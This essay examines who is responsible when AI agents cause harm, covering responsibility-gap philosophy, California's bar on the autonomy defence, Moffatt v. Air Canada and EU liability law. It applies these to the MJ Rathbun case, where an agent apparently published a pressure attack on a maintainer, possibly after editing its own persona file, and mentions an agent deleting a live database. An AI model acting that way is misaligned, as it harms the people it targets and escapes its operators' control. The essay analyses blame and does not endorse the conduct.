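None of this research concerned people who run AI agents. The closest evidence is Anthropic's report that most Claude Code users stayed on the lower effort setting even after the company made it more visible.

An operator who understands a setting and leaves it in place has adopted it. For this to apply, the operator must know that the setting exists, understand roughly what it does and be able to change it without much trouble. The setting must also have stayed the same since the operator looked at it. Someone who deletes OpenClaw's HEARTBEAT.md to stop the agent looking for work, without knowing that a missing file has the opposite effect, has not adopted the half-hourly search for tasks. Someone who rewrites most of SOUL.md but keeps the line inviting the agent to edit the file has a much weaker excuse.

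A platform maker is still responsible for a default when operators choose to keep it. Suppose 10,000 people run agents on a platform, 9,000 of them keep a certain default, and it gives each of their agents a one-in-a-thousand chance of publishing something harmful in a year. The platform maker should expect about nine harmful posts a year, while each operator can reasonably expect none. So the tendency to keep defaults partly excuses operators but strengthens the case against the maker. Since a platform needs some defaults, the maker should be judged on whether it picked a reasonable one given what it could have known.

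### Responsibility gaps and crumple zones

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. On his account, people are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control over it. A machine that learns while in use changes the rules it follows, so its maker and its operator can no longer fully predict or control it. If it causes harm, holding either responsible would be unjust. He concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

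Matthias's argument best fits the version of the MJ Rathbun case in which the agent rewrote its own persona file. But the operator would still have decided to run a self-editing program, give it a public blog and waive review. A person can control the decision to release something unpredictable without controlling what it does next. Matthias's conclusion follows only if responsibility requires foreseeing the particular act. If foreseeing the kind of act is enough, the responsibility gap is much smaller, but some of it remains, because an operator who took sensible precautions might still face an act that nobody had reason to expect.

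Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that the ways people already hold one another responsible are flexible enough to deal with such machines. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) accept that there is a gap but divide it into four, concerning blame, explaining oneself to others, public accountability and the duty to prevent future harm. This division is useful because a remedy for one gap may leave another open. Compulsory insurance, for example, would compensate a victim but would not provide anyone who could explain the act. Danaher (2016) similarly argues that people may want to punish somebody for what a robot did even when no one deserves it.

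Madeleine Clare Elish worried about the opposite error. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she describes how, when an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame despite having had little control over the system. This protects the system's reputation, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash. Her cases include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France flight 447. Awad and colleagues (2020) found some experimental support for this. When a human and a machine shared the driving of a car and both made a mistake, people blamed the machine less than the human.

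The employee with 14 seconds for each approval could easily become a crumple zone. MJ Rathbun's operator doesn't fit the description well, because they could have read the posts and chose not to. Elish's idea describes misplaced blame, so applying it requires a separate standard for where blame belongs, such as the tests of foresight and prevention. Without such a standard, a careless operator could use the idea as an excuse.

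### Can the agent itself be responsible?

Calling an act an agent choice doesn't imply that the agent is morally responsible for it. A dog can choose one bowl over another for a reason, but nobody holds it morally responsible as they would an adult.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, Christian List (2021) compares AI systems with companies and other organisations, which people already treat as responsible although they have no single mind. On his view, an agent can be responsible if it faces a choice that matters morally, can form judgements about the merits of its options, and controls which one it takes. He sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not meet these conditions.

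Opponents argue that machines lack the feelings needed for moral responsibility. Robert Sparrow (2007), writing about autonomous weapons, argued that a machine can't be responsible because punishment can't make it suffer. Carissa Véliz (2021) argues that algorithms are not moral agents because they have no feelings and so can't understand what it means to hurt someone. Floridi and Sanders (2004) took a middle position, arguing that an artificial agent can be the source of a moral wrong, and that people can correct or disconnect it, but that it doesn't deserve blame.

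The central question is whether moral responsibility requires experience or only the right kind of sensitivity to reasons. Experiments that change an agent's circumstances can provide evidence of such sensitivity, but they can't settle whether that sensitivity is enough for responsibility. An agent that stopped attacking people when told that attacks hurt them would come closer to meeting List's conditions than one that stopped only when a rule forbade it.

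This dispute matters less than it may seem, because the people around an agent would be no less responsible if the agent were responsible too. A manager who hires a reckless driver is responsible for the hiring, even though the driver is also to blame. The practical danger is that people will treat the agent's responsibility as a replacement for their own. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI and liability, quotes the legal scholar Michael Duffy's warning that those who have profited from AI might avoid liability if the law treated AI systems as persons.

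### Where the distinction matters in law

Whether somebody changed the system after its maker supplied it often matters more to the legal outcome than whether an act came from a default or from the agent. Some of the relevant legal rules determine who must compensate a victim, while others impose duties before anything has gone wrong.

#### California's bar on blaming the AI

California's AB 316 added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The section bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from raising the defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". It applies to any such defendant, including a hobbyist who ran an agent at home, although EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* describes it as a rule for businesses.

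In a later analysis, the California Legislature explains the concern behind the bill. Liability for harm usually depends on human action, and a defendant may escape it if the harm had an independent cause. The section prevents defendants from presenting their own AI as that cause. To establish liability, the victim still has to prove the rest of the case.

A finding that the agent chose the act is not in itself a defence. Evidence about settings can still change the outcome, because defendants may argue about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. If an operator had deleted a platform's advice to ask before posting, the platform maker could use the deletion as evidence of the operator's fault.

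The difficult cases will involve foreseeability. A developer might concede that autonomy is no defence, then argue that nobody could have foreseen the act because the model behaved so independently. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, feared that courts would exclude any evidence about an AI system. According to the California Senate Rules Committee, senators amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify which evidence defendants could still present. The section doesn't define where an argument about foreseeability becomes a forbidden argument about autonomy, so courts will have to decide.

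The committee said in its analysis that it knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the autonomy defence. Its one example of an attempt was Air Canada's alleged claim that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity". The decision in that case shows that this was the tribunal's own description of what the airline's argument amounted to.

#### The Air Canada chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, but a page linked from the same answer stated that the airline did not accept such requests after travel. Air Canada refused Moffatt a refund and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said.

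The tribunal found that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It made no difference whether the information came from the chatbot or an ordinary page, because both were part of the airline's website. The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 including interest and fees.

Nobody established whether the error came from a setting, an old document or the chatbot's own text generation. Mondaq's *It was my chatbot, not me* points out that Air Canada made no effort to explain how the chatbot worked or why it was wrong. Arguing that the chatbot chose to say it would not have helped the airline. A causal explanation could have helped only as evidence that the airline had taken care, for example if it had tested the chatbot thoroughly and the error was one that good testing would miss.

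The decision gives limited support to wider claims about agents. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats it as an incremental step beyond earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Its support is also limited because the duty arose from the relationship between an airline and its customer. Shambaugh was not a customer of MJ Rathbun's operator, and the agent posted on GitHub as well as on its own site.

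The Civil Resolution Tribunal's approach to missing evidence may carry over more easily. Air Canada was in the best position to prove what the reduced fare would have been but provided nothing, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure. An operator or company runs a similar risk if it holds an agent's logs and has no good reason for failing to produce them.

#### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, so both a model developer and a platform maker can be providers. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. An operator who runs an agent for work is therefore usually a deployer, while a hobbyist may have no duties under the Act.

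The heaviest duties, which do not apply yet, concern high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. Providers of these systems will have to manage foreseeable risks, build in logging and make human oversight possible. Deployers will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

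Anyone, including a deployer, becomes the provider of a high-risk system by putting their own name on it, modifying it substantially, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A company that sets a general office agent to rank job applicants takes on the provider's duties. Editing the same agent's persona file to make it ruder would not normally have that effect. For the separate rules on general-purpose models, the European Commission's guidelines suggest that a modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training, so editing a text file, which involves no training, would not count.

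The distinction between a default and an agent choice therefore changes little here, because a provider's duties cover foreseeable risks from the whole system, including both shipped settings and the model's tendencies. Whether a deployer has overridden a default can matter a great deal, because an override may turn the deployer into a provider.

The Act doesn't determine who compensates a victim. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) explains that this remains largely a matter for national law, including laws that implement EU directives. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it in 2025.

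#### The new EU rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software, without proof that they were careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. A correction published in May 2026 applies the directive to products that reach the market after 8 December. Summaries such as Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) give the date as "after 9 December", which would exclude products first sold that day. In June, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, only Hungary had adopted its national law, and ten other member states had published drafts.

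Whether harm came from a platform default or an agent's choice hardly matters to the injured person. Under the European Union directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. The preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for resulting harm. Warnings alone can't make a defective product safe, so a platform maker could not escape liability just by describing a dangerous default in its documentation.

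The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, they need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it unless the defendant rebuts it. The preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. Claimants also don't have to choose between suing the maker of a product and the maker of a defective component, because each can be liable for the whole loss.

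The distinction matters much more for dividing liability among the defendants. Suppose a company sells a home assistant built on another company's model, and the assistant injures someone. The model's developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the assistant's design or its maker's instructions. Experiments that swap the model and the settings could determine which company pays. If the harm came from an interaction between the model and the settings, the developer might struggle to prove that the defect was due to the assistant alone.

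Overriding a platform's defaults can also affect liability. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, becomes liable as its manufacturer. Unless product-safety rules set another threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer had not foreseen, and also creates or increases a hazard. A platform that invites users to rewrite a persona file has presumably foreseen many such changes. The original manufacturer remains liable even if a third party's act also contributed to the damage, but a court can reduce the compensation if the injured person was at fault. An operator who removed a safeguard from their own agent and was later injured by that agent could therefore receive less compensation.

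The directive covers only death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data that people don't use professionally. It excludes damage to reputation and purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's terms, which leave the customer to bear losses from an AI agent. Under the directive, a company that sells an agent under its own name would be liable for an injury even if it wasn't at fault, but a customer whose agent only spent too much would not be covered.

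An incident like Replit's deletion of a live database would also fall outside the directive if the data were for professional use. Eversheds Sutherland's summary suggests that data with mixed private and professional use is covered, but the European Union text excludes it. Even for private data, there may be no loss to compensate if the owner can restore it all for free.

Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt as well. A company that builds a volunteer's published agent platform into a commercial product can be liable for defects in the volunteer's code, even though the volunteer may not be.

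The directive may also not cover damage that agents do during testing, because a manufacturer is exempt if it neither put the product on the market nor put it into service. Only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive, so Hugging Face could not have used it to claim for the attack on its systems. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents have intensified the debate over who is responsible for harm that occurs before commercial release. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers disagree about whether to bring back separate AI liability rules.

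### The MJ Rathbun case under the four tests

This table applies the tests to three accounts of how the attack came about. Shambaugh gave the first two a combined probability of 75% and the third 20%. The entries are moral judgements based on the public record, and some would change if more facts became public.

| Party and test | Operator wrote the combative file | Agent edited the file itself | Operator ordered or approved the attack |
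|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: foresight | Yes, in kind | Yes, in kind | Yes, as misuse |
| Developer: prevention | Partly, through training | Partly, through training | Partly, by training the model to refuse |
| Developer: knowledge | No sign of any | No sign of any | No sign of any |
| Developer: undertaking | Unknown, as the model is unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Platform maker: foresight | Yes, in kind | Yes; its default file invited edits | Yes, as misuse |
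| Platform maker: prevention | Partly, by requiring approval for posts | Partly, by locking the file | Hardly |
| Platform maker: knowledge | No sign of any | No sign of any | No sign of any |
| Platform maker: undertaking | Little; it called its safety text advisory | Little | Little |
| Operator: foresight | Yes | Yes, in kind | Yes; intended or accepted it |
| Operator: prevention | Yes | Yes | Yes |
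| Operator: knowledge | Only afterwards | Only afterwards, and perhaps not of the edits | Beforehand |
| Operator: undertaking | Running an agent in other people's projects | The same | The same |
| Agent: foresight | Probably; the post was an attempt to apply pressure | Probably | Probably |
| Agent: prevention | It could have stayed silent | It could have stayed silent | It could have refused |
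| Agent: knowledge | Of its own post, though some details were false | The same | The same |
| Agent: undertaking | Disputed whether it can have any | Disputed | Disputed |

The cases differ most in what the operator knew. Someone who wrote a combative file and stopped paying attention was careless, while someone who ordered the attack meant to harm a person. If the agent had rewritten the file itself, the operator would have been less able to predict the tone of its posts, but had still set it up to publish them without reading them first.

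The platform maker is more responsible if the agent made its own file combative, because the platform shipped with an invitation to edit that file. If the operator ordered the attack, no default was likely to prevent it. Curtis, a commenter who was promoting his own agent software, argued that an approval queue would have held the post as a draft until the operator released it. That would have stopped only an attack the operator didn't want, and an operator in the habit of answering "dont ask me" might have approved even that one without reading it.

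In every column, the operator could have prevented the attack and chose to run an agent among volunteers who had not agreed to take part in an experiment. The operator is also responsible for leaving the agent running after the criticism, regardless of how the attack began.

Shambaugh's remaining explanation, to which he gave a 5% probability, is that a person was posing as an agent. The same judgement holds in that case. The person would be the author of the attack, and the rows for the agent and the platform maker would no longer apply. A developer might still have supplied a chatbot that wrote the text.

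We can draw some conclusions about responsibility from Shambaugh's odds without solving the case. He gives a total of 25% to the explanations in which a human intended or approved the attack, well short of the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". But in all his explanations, a person either wrote the attack or could have stopped it by supervising the agent. His odds are informal and leave out the possibility that the operator told the agent to answer him without specifying how. That would be worse than general carelessness but not as bad as ordering an attack.

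The agent's rows apply only if an artificial agent can be responsible at all. Readers who think it can't may delete those rows without changing the other twelve. Holding the agent responsible should not lower the operator's responsibility, because the operator failed to supervise it either way.

None of these judgements would help a victim who can't find the person responsible. MJ Rathbun's operator came forward voluntarily but stayed anonymous. Shambaugh has called for rules that would make operators liable and agents traceable to their owners, and for platforms to be required to enforce those rules.
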